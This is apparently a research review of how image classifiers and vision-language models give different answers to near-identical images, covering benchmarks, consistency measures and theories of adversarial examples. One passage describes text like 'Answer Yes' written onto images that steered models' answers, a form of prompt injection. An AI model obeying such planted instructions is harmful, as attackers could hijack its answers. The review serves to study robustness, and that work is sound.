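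Judging from the two results together, failures probably cluster in a minority of scenes. The label would change from frame to frame in those scenes but stay the same in most others. If each of 20 neighbouring frames had an independent 3 percent chance of failure, 46 percent of the sets would contain at least one failure, yet the best model in the later study lost only 8 points on videos from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and only one had its frames reviewed.

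### Five phones in front of one screen

The water-bottle photographs came from a single phone, but most of the study by Cidon and colleagues compares different phones. They mounted five phone models, from an iPhone XR to an inexpensive LG, in front of a computer screen in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The screen displayed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed them from five angles, producing 68,125 photographs in total. One MobileNetV2 with fixed weights classified them all, so any difference in its classifications came from the photographs.

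Cidon and colleagues measure instability, the share of scenes that the model judges correctly in at least one near-identical photo and wrongly in at least one other. This measure doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another, such as when the model labels a backpack "pillow" in one phone's photo and "purse" in another's. The researchers also checked the labels by hand and accepted both "wine bottle" and "red wine" for a bottle of red wine, so a switch between those two doesn't count either.

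Overall, 14 to 17 percent of the images were unstable, although accuracy was similar on every phone. To find out why, Cidon and colleagues varied one stage at a time. For the first three rows of the table, they started from raw photographs taken by the iPhone and the Samsung. For the last row, they used five other phones to run the model on the same stored pictures.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
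|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0 to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9 to 55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 49.96 and 54.75% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | not given | 0.64% |

Compression had almost no effect on accuracy, which was slightly higher on the most heavily compressed JPEGs than on the least compressed. Yet 7.6 percent of the photographs got a correct label at one quality setting and a wrong one at another.

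Image processing turns the sensor's readings into a visible picture through steps such as correcting colours and reducing noise. Phones do this in specialised chips that outsiders cannot fully control, so Cidon and colleagues used two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, as stand-ins. Accuracy was 4.79 points higher with ImageMagick. Instability, the share of photographs classified correctly with only one of the programs, was 14.11 percent. About 9.45 percent were right only with ImageMagick and 4.66 percent only with Photoshop. The difference in accuracy therefore accounts for about a third of the changes, and the rest cancel out because they are split evenly between the programs.

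The small effect in the last row came from how two of the phones decoded JPEG files. It disappeared when Cidon and colleagues switched to PNG files, so the processors themselves made no difference to the labels.

The model's confidence was low on most unstable images, and it was about the same whether the model was right or wrong. A noticeable group of photographs had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another. Rejecting low-confidence answers would therefore remove many unstable judgments but could let some confident mistakes through. Counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30 percent, though many applications need a single answer.

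The study covers five kinds of object and one small network from 2018, and it uses photographs of a screen instead of real objects, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models or scenes. The comparison between accuracy and instability is more reliable because both figures come from the same photographs.

### Two benchmarks for corruptions

Strong noise, fog or blur can hide an object, so a changed judgment may not be surprising. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore built two test sets from ImageNet's validation images, one for corruptions of varying strength and one for very small changes.

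ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. They include noise, several types of blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. The tester compares the model's label for each corrupted image with the correct label. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for each kind is relative to the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 network:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five strengths)

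The average over the 15 kinds is 100 percent for AlexNet by definition and 76.7 percent for ResNet-50, a later network. ResNet-50's lower score reflects its lower error rate on clean images (23.9 percent, against 43.5 for AlexNet), not greater robustness. When each network's clean error is subtracted first, ResNet-50 scores 105 percent, which means that corruption lowered its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

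ImageNet-C measures accuracy and can miss changes of judgment, whereas ImageNet-P compares the model's labels with each other. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts from a clean image and changes it a little at a time, for example by sliding it one pixel per frame, tilting it or making it brighter. The measure is

flip probability = (neighbouring frames with different top labels) / (all pairs of neighbouring frames)

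Noisy frames have no natural order, so the formula compares each one with the clean image. The formula does not use the correct label.

Suppose a sequence has five frames of an otter. A model that answers "otter, otter, seal, otter, otter" makes one error and two flips. A model that answers "otter" four times and then "seal" also makes one error, but flips only once. The two models have the same error rate, but the first has a higher flip probability.

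When an image's size changed slightly from one frame to the next, ResNet-18 changed its label 15.6 percent of the time, or almost five times per image over 30 steps.

Networks can also rank differently on the two test sets. VGG networks made more errors than ResNets on ImageNet-C but were at least as stable on ImageNet-P. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, made VGG-19 better on ImageNet-C and worse on ImageNet-P. Larger networks did better on both. The average flip rate relative to AlexNet's was 58.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 43.2 percent for ResNeXt-101, a much bigger network of a related design.

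### People looking at degraded pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three networks on the same degraded images. Both had to choose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because few people can tell apart the hundred or so dog breeds in ImageNet. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, to limit how long they could process it, because the networks process an image in a single pass.

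The experiments covered twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human trials, though only three to six people took part in each experiment. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and altered colours. People did slightly better than networks when contrast was low, and much better with random noise, blur and rotation.

The networks' errors also became concentrated in a few categories. With strong noise, ResNet-152 labeled almost every picture "bottle", whatever it showed, so its answers were consistent but useless. People's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories.

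These figures are for networks published by 2016, so they are weak evidence of how people compare with current models. The experiment measured accuracy at each level of distortion, not how often a person would give different answers to two nearly identical pictures.

### Training on everyday changes

An obvious remedy is to show the network such changes during training. Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 with an extra term in the loss that compares the outputs for two similar images:

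L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · Lₛ(x, x′)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss on an image x, Lₛ measures how much the model's outputs for x and a similar image x′ differ, and α sets the weight of Lₛ. One version of Lₛ compares the features computed just before the label, and the other compares the probabilities.

After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs, instability between the Samsung and the iPhone was 7.22 percent. Adding the term, with the matching iPhone photograph as x′, reduced it to 3.91 percent, or to 4.22 percent with only ten iPhone photographs per class. Using random changes to colour, brightness and compression required no new photographs and, with the probability version, gave 4.52 percent, compared with 6.62 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy also rose slightly.

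Cidon and colleagues report an overall reduction of up to about 75 percent but don't state the baseline. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the reduction is 46 percent, from 7.22 to 3.91 percent. They may have calculated the 75 percent from the roughly 15 percent found across all five phones, but that would compare a result from five phones with a result from two.

Gains of this kind can be narrow. Shankar and colleagues found that training networks on images with added noise, blur or compression did not reduce the drop in accuracy between video frames. Extra training on the videos raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid from 67.5 to 80.8 percent but left the drop at 15 points. On Youtube-BB, it reduced the drop from 13.2 to 9.4 points. An adversarially trained network lost slightly less than most (13.5 and 10.4 points on the two datasets), but its initial accuracy on the chosen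 frames was only about 54 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network on each kind of distortion, and each network then beat people on the distortion it had learned. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. Training on eight distortions at once helped little with a ninth. When the ninth was one of these two kinds of noise, accuracy was 11 to 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent for guessing and over 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

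Other methods have had broader effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken. It still cut the flip probability by 41 percent on a smaller version of ImageNet-P, and it helped against noise, blur, weather and digital changes. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), which trains a network partly on labels from an earlier network, reports significant gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P.

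## Vision-language models asked about almost identical images

A vision-language model gives a written answer to a question about an image, so its judgment depends on the question as well as the pixels. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, a picture and the question "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered "yes", but when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered "no". It also answered "no" when they reworded the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

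A test of the image alone therefore has to keep the wording of the question identical. It also has to rule out chance, because these models often pick each word at random, with more likely words picked more often, and so can give two different answers to the same image and question. Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced this sampling with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely word. Finally, the change to the image must not alter the right answer. Tilting a picture doesn't affect the answer to "Is the man wearing a gray suit?", but it could affect the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?"

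The researchers mostly avoided the problem of matching differently worded answers by using questions that call for a yes or no, a letter, or a single word or phrase.

### Twenty-seven versions of one image

Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each image. They shifted the image sideways by 4 to 16 pixels in eight versions, and cropped it or added a border of up to 16 pixels in another eight. They shrank it slightly in three, rotated it by 30 degrees in two, and wrote red text such as "Answer 'Yes'" near the centre in the other six.

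The shifts wrap around, so an object at the edge can end up in two pieces. The moving crops in the earlier shift studies are closer to real camera movement.

To measure how much the answers vary, they use answer entropy:

H = −Σ p_a log p_a

where p_a is the share of versions that got answer a. Counting the original, there are 28 versions of each image. If all 28 get the same answer, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, 27 "yes" and one "no" give 0.15, and an even split gives 0.69. An image counts as visually stable only if its entropy is 0, so the share of stable images is the worst-case consistency for this list of changes.

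Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct or which answer the model gave for the original image. If the single "no" came from the original, all 27 alterations changed the answer, but the entropy is still 0.15. The researchers therefore also report the share of altered copies whose answer differs from the original's.

Most of their tests used open-weight models, but they also ran OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 images from the NaturalBench benchmark. NaturalBench pairs each question with two images that have different right answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image.

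| Change | GPT-4o, images with a changed answer | GPT-4o, copies with a changed answer | Gemini, images | Gemini, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 19% | 8% | 17% | 7% |
| Crop or border | 18% | 8% | 17% | 7% |
| Rotation | 15% | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Shrinking | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Shrinking plus border | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Text on the image | 92% | 34% | 41% | 12% |
| Any of the 27 | 93% | 14% | 49% | 8% |

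The 93 percent for GPT-4o comes almost entirely from the text added to the pictures. A picture with a command written across it is not nearly identical to the original, and a model that follows the command has a different problem from one that changes its answer after a small shift. In one breakdown, accuracy on questions whose right answer was "yes" fell from 73 to 52 percent when the text was an instruction to answer "No", and rose from 73 to 81 percent when it was an instruction to answer "Yes". This is a security concern because an attacker could write instructions into a picture, but it is weak evidence about how models handle similar images.

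The table doesn't give a combined figure that excludes text. For GPT-4o, that figure must be between 19 percent, the figure for shifts alone, and 71 percent, the sum of the five rows without text. Per altered copy, the rate without text is about 8 percent.

The changes are also concentrated in certain images. If each of the eight shifts had an independent 8 percent chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about 49 percent of images would be affected, but only 19 percent were. The type of question probably explains part of this. On another benchmark, SeedBench, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31 percent of counting questions, 31 percent of questions about text in the image, and 14 percent of questions about the scene as a whole.

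Some of the changed answers after rotation may be legitimate, because NaturalBench has many questions about direction and position. Rosenfeld and colleagues used another model to separate these questions from the rest, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the questions about direction changed more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the other answers changed too.

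### Faint distortions and lost accuracy

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is a larger benchmark that covers more kinds of change but mainly measures accuracy. It tested 11 open-weight models from four families on 49 kinds of distortion. It applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, in only one form, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from MMBench, where the answer usually depends on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

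How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Across nine models on MMBench, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while faint glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally as if the scene were behind frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Glass blur also did less harm at higher strengths, with the Qwen models losing 7.0 points at the lowest strength and 4.1 at the highest.

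Accuracy fell most under resampling, which recalculates the image on a different pixel grid, and under geometric warping. The strongest resampling setting lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and the strongest elastic warping lowered it by 23 to 29 points. These distortions are strong, so the results are weak evidence about images that look almost the same. Most faint distortions did little harm. On MMBench, 64 to 90 percent of the 42 faint settings, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by no more than one point.

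Some of the measured losses may not come from model errors. Turning the picture upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, and mirroring it by 6.9, but the benchmark keeps the original answer in both cases. It would therefore mark a model wrong for correctly reporting that an object has moved from left to right.

Average accuracy can hide changed answers, so Saxena and colleagues also counted answers that went from right to wrong. They found more of these under resampling and geometric changes than under changes to colour, noise or compression. The count leaves out answers that went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

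A model can also give consistent answers because it hardly uses the image. One that ignored the image completely would be perfectly consistent, like the classifier that labels every picture "cat". When the researchers removed the images, average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The smallest Qwen model tested answered 31.5 percent of MMMU-Pro questions correctly with the image and 24.4 percent without it.

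### Slight changes in exposure

Newer closed models also change their answers, though less often than small open-weight ones. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) varied the exposure of images in physics questions from M3CoT, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning. They drew 15 versions of each image at random and compared the answer for each version with the answer for the original. A question apparently counts as flipped if any version changed the answer.

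| Model | Accuracy on original images | Questions with a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are almost equally accurate, but Claude's answers flipped on more than twice as many questions. The exposure changes ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 of a stop, brighter or darker. Brightening by that much means 37 to 57 percent more light, which a person comparing the two pictures might notice, but it shouldn't affect the answer to a physics question.

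Some of the flips reported for the two closed models may come from random sampling. Jung and colleagues confirm that they used greedy decoding for the open-weight models, but for the closed models they say only that they used it where it was available. With 15 tries per question, if an answer had a 1 percent chance of changing on each try for reasons unrelated to the image, 14 percent of questions would flip at least once. Asking about the unaltered image 15 times would show how many flips to expect without any change in exposure.

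Different models tend to give unstable answers to the same questions. Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer, Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31. This doesn't rule out random sampling as the cause, since it would also affect hard questions most.

When a model writes out its reasoning, one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B began with identical text for two nearly identical images of a robot scene, then wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other, and ended with different predictions of the robot's action. The wording usually diverges where the two most likely next words have similar probabilities. Their probabilities were less than 0.3 apart at 93 percent of the points where the wording diverged, compared with 12 percent of other points.

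A model can change many of its answers even when its accuracy hardly moves. Saxena and colleagues found that the strongest JPEG compression they tested lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL models on MMBench by only 0.3 points. Jung and colleagues found that compressing images twice, at fairly high quality, flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's answer at least once on 43.6 percent of physics questions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the questions were different and the second test gave the model several chances to flip on each one. But the pattern matches the results for phone photographs, where compression changed many labels and left accuracy almost the same.

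The same researchers propose a repair called FlipDir. It finds directions in the model's internal numbers that tend to shift when an answer flips, and weakens them whenever the two most likely next words have similar probabilities. For exposure changes on the physics questions, it restored Qwen3-VL-8B's original answer in 64.5 percent of flipped cases. It also changed the answer for 12.6 percent of the unaltered images. Because the goal is consistency, restoring a wrong original answer counts as a success.

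### Changes in resolution

Enlarging an image or placing it on a larger white canvas adds no information. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested both changes, at 1.5 to 6 times the original size, on ten open-weight models with 1,000 questions. It measured how many of a model's right answers stayed right, averaged over the sizes, and how many of its wrong answers became right.

Models that handled one change well could handle another poorly. Pixtral-12B kept 89 percent of its right answers when the image was enlarged, but only about half when white space extended the canvas in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 68 percent under enlargement and about 84 percent with the extended canvas.

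Many wrong answers also became right. Llama-3.2-11B was wrong on about half of the original images, but wrong under every condition on only 11.4 percent of them. Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors come from a basic inability to reason about the question. That conclusion seems too strong, because they tried five kinds of change at several sizes, and a model that guesses will eventually guess right. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94 percent of the time. The result is good evidence that the answers are unstable, but weaker evidence that the model could answer the questions without guessing.

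### Does model size help?

Larger models are often more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, but there are many exceptions. In the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave a different answer under at least one of the 27 changes for 52 percent of images, compared with 36 percent for the 7-billion version.

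Saxena and colleagues fitted a trend to each model family with at least two sizes. On MMBench, the average loss of accuracy shrank by 0.4 to 1.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. On MMMU-Pro, it shrank in two families but grew by about 3 points for Qwen. The larger Qwen models depended more on the images in MMMU-Pro, so they had more accuracy to lose. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 17 points for the largest model and 7 for the smallest. These trends are rough because each family has only two or three models.

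The clearest exception to larger models being more robust came when images were enlarged. Schild and de Melo found that the share of correct answers that stayed correct after enlargement fell from 84 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 78 percent for the 4-billion and 68 percent for the 8-billion version. In the older Qwen families, the larger version did better. Size predicts robustness even less well across families. Gemma-3-12B is larger than Qwen3-VL-8B but changed its answers more often when exposure changed, and Jung and colleagues found that flip rates followed accuracy rather than parameter count.

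Accuracy doesn't reliably predict consistency either. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the least accurate of the ten models in the resolution study, but the most consistent of the five open-weight models that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested on NaturalBench. It changed its answer on 23 percent of images, possibly because it shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which reduces a 16-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide to about 5 pixels. In the resolution study, however, it was among the models that lost the most right answers.

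Reasoning before answering doesn't clearly help. On MMBench, the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models lost an average of 1.9 and 2.5 points when they answered directly, calculated from Saxena and colleagues' figures. The versions trained to reason first lost 1.8 and 3.0 points.

### Stable answers that are wrong

If a model keeps its answer when the image changes slightly, the answer is more likely to be right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 78.7 percent of NaturalBench questions overall, but on 88 percent of those where its answer stayed the same despite slight image changes. When the answer also stayed the same after the question was reworded and translated into 11 languages, accuracy was 91 percent, though only 43 percent of questions met all of these conditions.

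Rosenfeld and colleagues' figures imply that the model was right on only about 56 to 62 percent of the unstable questions (the range comes from two different figures for the share of stable questions). Most of the unstable questions offer two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers used the stability of small open-weight models' answers to train a simple classifier that predicts which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers are correct. It picked out 40 percent of the correct answers, and 92 percent of its picks were right. At the same precision, selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence found only 21 percent of the correct ones. Since 82 percent of all Gemini's answers were correct, the classifier is useful for filtering answers but far from guaranteeing that they are right.

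Part of the connection comes from confidence, which correlated strongly with visual stability (0.76) in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The connection may be weaker when models write long answers. Jung and colleagues found that the margin between the most likely words for the original image barely predicted whether the answer would change.

Checking whether a model's answer stays the same across versions of an image can't reveal an error repeated in every version. A model that can't tell a viceroy butterfly from a monarch will probably give the same wrong answer however far the picture shifts. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, studied this problem with charts, which a program can redraw in different styles without changing the data. They put 900 questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and redrew each chart eight times. On 97 questions, at least 75 percent of the answers agreed,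 but the shared answer was wrong. Agreement was still informative overall, since it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 79 percent of the time.

Suppose a bar in a chart stands for 40, but a model always reads values 10 too high. It answers 50 in every chart style, so its consistency is 100 percent. Khanbayov and Kurban propose changing the data instead of the style, so that the correct answer changes in a known way. If they double the data, the bar stands for 80 and the model answers 90. Doubling its first answer gives 100, so the two answers conflict, and a tester can see this without knowing the correct value.

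Doubling the data does not expose a model that reads every value as twice its true size. For a bar that stands for 40, the model answers 80 at first and 160 after the doubling, which is consistent. Adding 10 to the data does expose the error, because the bar then stands for 50 and the model answers 100 instead of 90, its first answer plus 10. More generally, suppose a model reads a true value a as αa + β. Multiplying the data by c produces a mismatch of β(1 − c), and adding δ produces a mismatch of δ(α − 1). Both are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, that is, if the model reads the chart correctly. The two edits together therefore catch every error of this form, provided that the model makes the same error on both charts.

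Other errors can escape detection. For example, if a model always confuses labels A and B, swapping the two labels also swaps its wrong answers, so they still look consistent. A set of such edits flagged 52 of the 97 stable wrong answers, at a threshold that also flagged 14 percent of correct ones.

The share of stable wrong answers may differ for photographs, since restyled charts are not near-identical images. The repair is also harder to apply to photographs because it requires the data behind the picture. NaturalBench similarly pairs each question with two images that require different answers, but someone has to find and label those images.

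## Why a tiny change can move the judgment

Researchers disagree about why image models judge near-identical images differently. Most explanations concern adversarial examples, and one concerns shifts of the image. Several causes can act in the same network, so the explanations only partly conflict.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to tiny changes because they behave too much like a single weighted sum. Researchers had earlier speculated that the cause was almost the opposite, extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

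Suppose the lead of "bottle" over "bubble" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in an image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by one level out of 255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by one level. Every one of these changes reduces the lead, by a total of

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Under the softmax function, a lead of 5.9 means odds of about 365 to 1 between the two labels. An invisible change of one level can therefore cancel a very confident judgment. In general, the lead shifts by the product of the number of values, the average size of a weight, and the change per value.

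If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out. The typical shift is then

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The shift from the deliberate change is 388 times as large as the shift from random noise, and 388 is the square root of 150,528. To match the deliberate change, random noise would have to move every value by about 388 levels, which is more than the full range.

The same arithmetic applies to simple models that are not highly nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Moving every pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99 percent. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because engineers build them from components that respond almost linearly and so are easier to train. Their one-step search, which treats the network as linear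 near the image, made a deeper MNIST network misjudge 89.4 percent of the digits.

Training that network on images with random noise hardly helped. The network still misjudged 86.2 or 90.4 percent of the altered digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 17.9 percent after adversarial training. This fits the explanation, because random noise almost never points in the damaging direction.

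*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the premise that networks are nearly linear around an image. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so one can count the pieces between an image and its altered copy. The paper found significantly more pieces in the direction of the one-step search than in a random direction, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too broad, because a score's slope can change many times on the way to the altered image while the score still moves steadily toward the wrong label. Small changes can therefore add up without exact linearity. But the finding weakens the claim that networks fail because they are too linear.

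The number of pixels also can't fully explain why the attack works, because real evidence for a label adds up over all the pixels too. If half the weights in the example were positive and an image had 1 at every positive weight and 0 at every negative one, the lead would be about 750, and losing 5.9 would not change the judgment. The attack works only because trained models use much weaker evidence.

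This explains why adversarial examples work and why random noise is relatively harmless. It doesn't explain the water-bottle photographs, because nobody chose the sensor noise to change the model's output. In the example, random changes of one level rarely shift the lead by more than 0.05, so they would change the label only in a near tie.

### Geometry in many dimensions

A second explanation attributes this sensitivity to the space of possible inputs rather than the network. Diochnos and colleagues consider strings of n zeros and ones, all equally likely. They prove that for any classifier that is wrong on 1 percent of the strings, an attacker can raise the error to 50 percent by changing about 1.17√n digits per string. For strings of 10,000 digits, that is 117 digits, or 1.17 percent of the string.

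A random string of 10,000 binary digits contains 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the 1 percent of strings with the fewest ones have about 4,884 or fewer. Suppose the classifier gets these strings wrong. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and an attacker can turn any of them into an error by changing at most about 116 ones to zeros. The isoperimetric inequality shows that if the same number of errors were arranged in any other way, at least as many strings would lie within that distance of an error.

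Raising the error rate from 1 to 99 percent takes about 234 changes. Making the classifier more accurate helps little. If it started with one error in a million strings, about 238 changes would still raise the error rate to 50 percent, by the same calculation.

Images are not uniformly random strings, and Diochnos and colleagues say that neither their bounds nor the others proved at the time cover the distributions that generate images. They note that the results might carry over if a smooth function could turn simple random inputs into natural images. But Yang and colleagues measured class separation in several datasets and showed that a robust classifier exists for the images in them, which suggests that the results do not carry over.

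Even if the bound did apply to images, it would not explain imperceptible changes. For a black-and-white image the size of an MNIST digit, it allows about 33 flipped pixels out of 784. Tramèr and colleagues got people to see a different digit by flipping only about 26. The geometric argument makes it less surprising that an accurate classifier has errors near most inputs, but there is little evidence that it explains why image models fail.

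### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that training photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the correct label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns alongside visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can therefore change the network's judgment by altering these patterns, without visibly changing the picture.

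They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the correct label. It is robustly useful if this is still true after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

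Fragile features, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust, meet the first condition but not the second.

Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn from fragile features alone:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
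4. Do the same for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabeled to a person. The target class is random in one version and follows a fixed rule in the other. For example, the rule might label every dog "cat" and every cat "bird".

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
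|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives the more striking result. A network that learned from the visible animals would label ordinary dogs "cat" and get nearly every test image wrong, but the network trained under this rule was right 43.7 percent of the time. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real cats and help to identify them.

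In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features from the training data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same final features for both. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images by the ordinary method, without searching for adversarial examples. This network had good accuracy on unaltered images and resisted attacks fairly well. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method.

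The explanation also accounts for transfer, where an alteration that fools one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably find the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images labeled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

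Critics have mostly disputed how much the experiment proves. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh found that some robust features leak into the training set with random targets and account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with the fixed rule, because there the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the definition used by Ilyas and colleagues would classify a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one as a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

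The more serious objection is that some adversarial examples seem to contain no useful patterns. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are "useful", since a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone if they are as useful as natural ones.

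### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If fragile features help a model classify ordinary images, then a model that ignores them should make more errors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this idea as a theorem. The theorem is about robust accuracy, which requires judgments to be correct as well as consistent. Consistency alone can be easy to achieve but of little use, as with a model that labels every image "cat".

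In their model, each input has one strong clue and many weak ones. The correct answer y is +1 or −1. The strong clue equals y in 95 percent of cases and −y in the rest. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above 0 when y is +1 and slightly below 0 when y is −1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of y. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign about 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong clue. But an attacker who moves every weak clue by 0.06 changes the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is right only 0.1 percent of the time. The strong clue stays 95 percent reliable under the same attack because moving it by 0.06 does not change its sign.

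Combining the clues does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of at most e on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19e.

| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |

To see where the last row comes from, take an input whose correct answer is +1 and whose strong clue is right. The attacker shifts the weak clues so that they point to −1. The result looks just like an unaltered input whose answer is −1 and whose strong clue is wrong. Such inputs make up 5 percent of all cases, and a classifier with a total error of 1 percent can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. On the other four fifths it answers −1, which is wrong for the altered input. It therefore survives the attack in at most a fifth of the 95 percent of cases where the strong clue is right,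 which is 19 percent. (If it makes all its errors on those inputs, it has none left that could help it elsewhere.)

Real networks show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites Su and colleagues' comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, in which the more accurate networks were more vulnerable. The defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard are also several percentage points less accurate than comparable ordinary ones.

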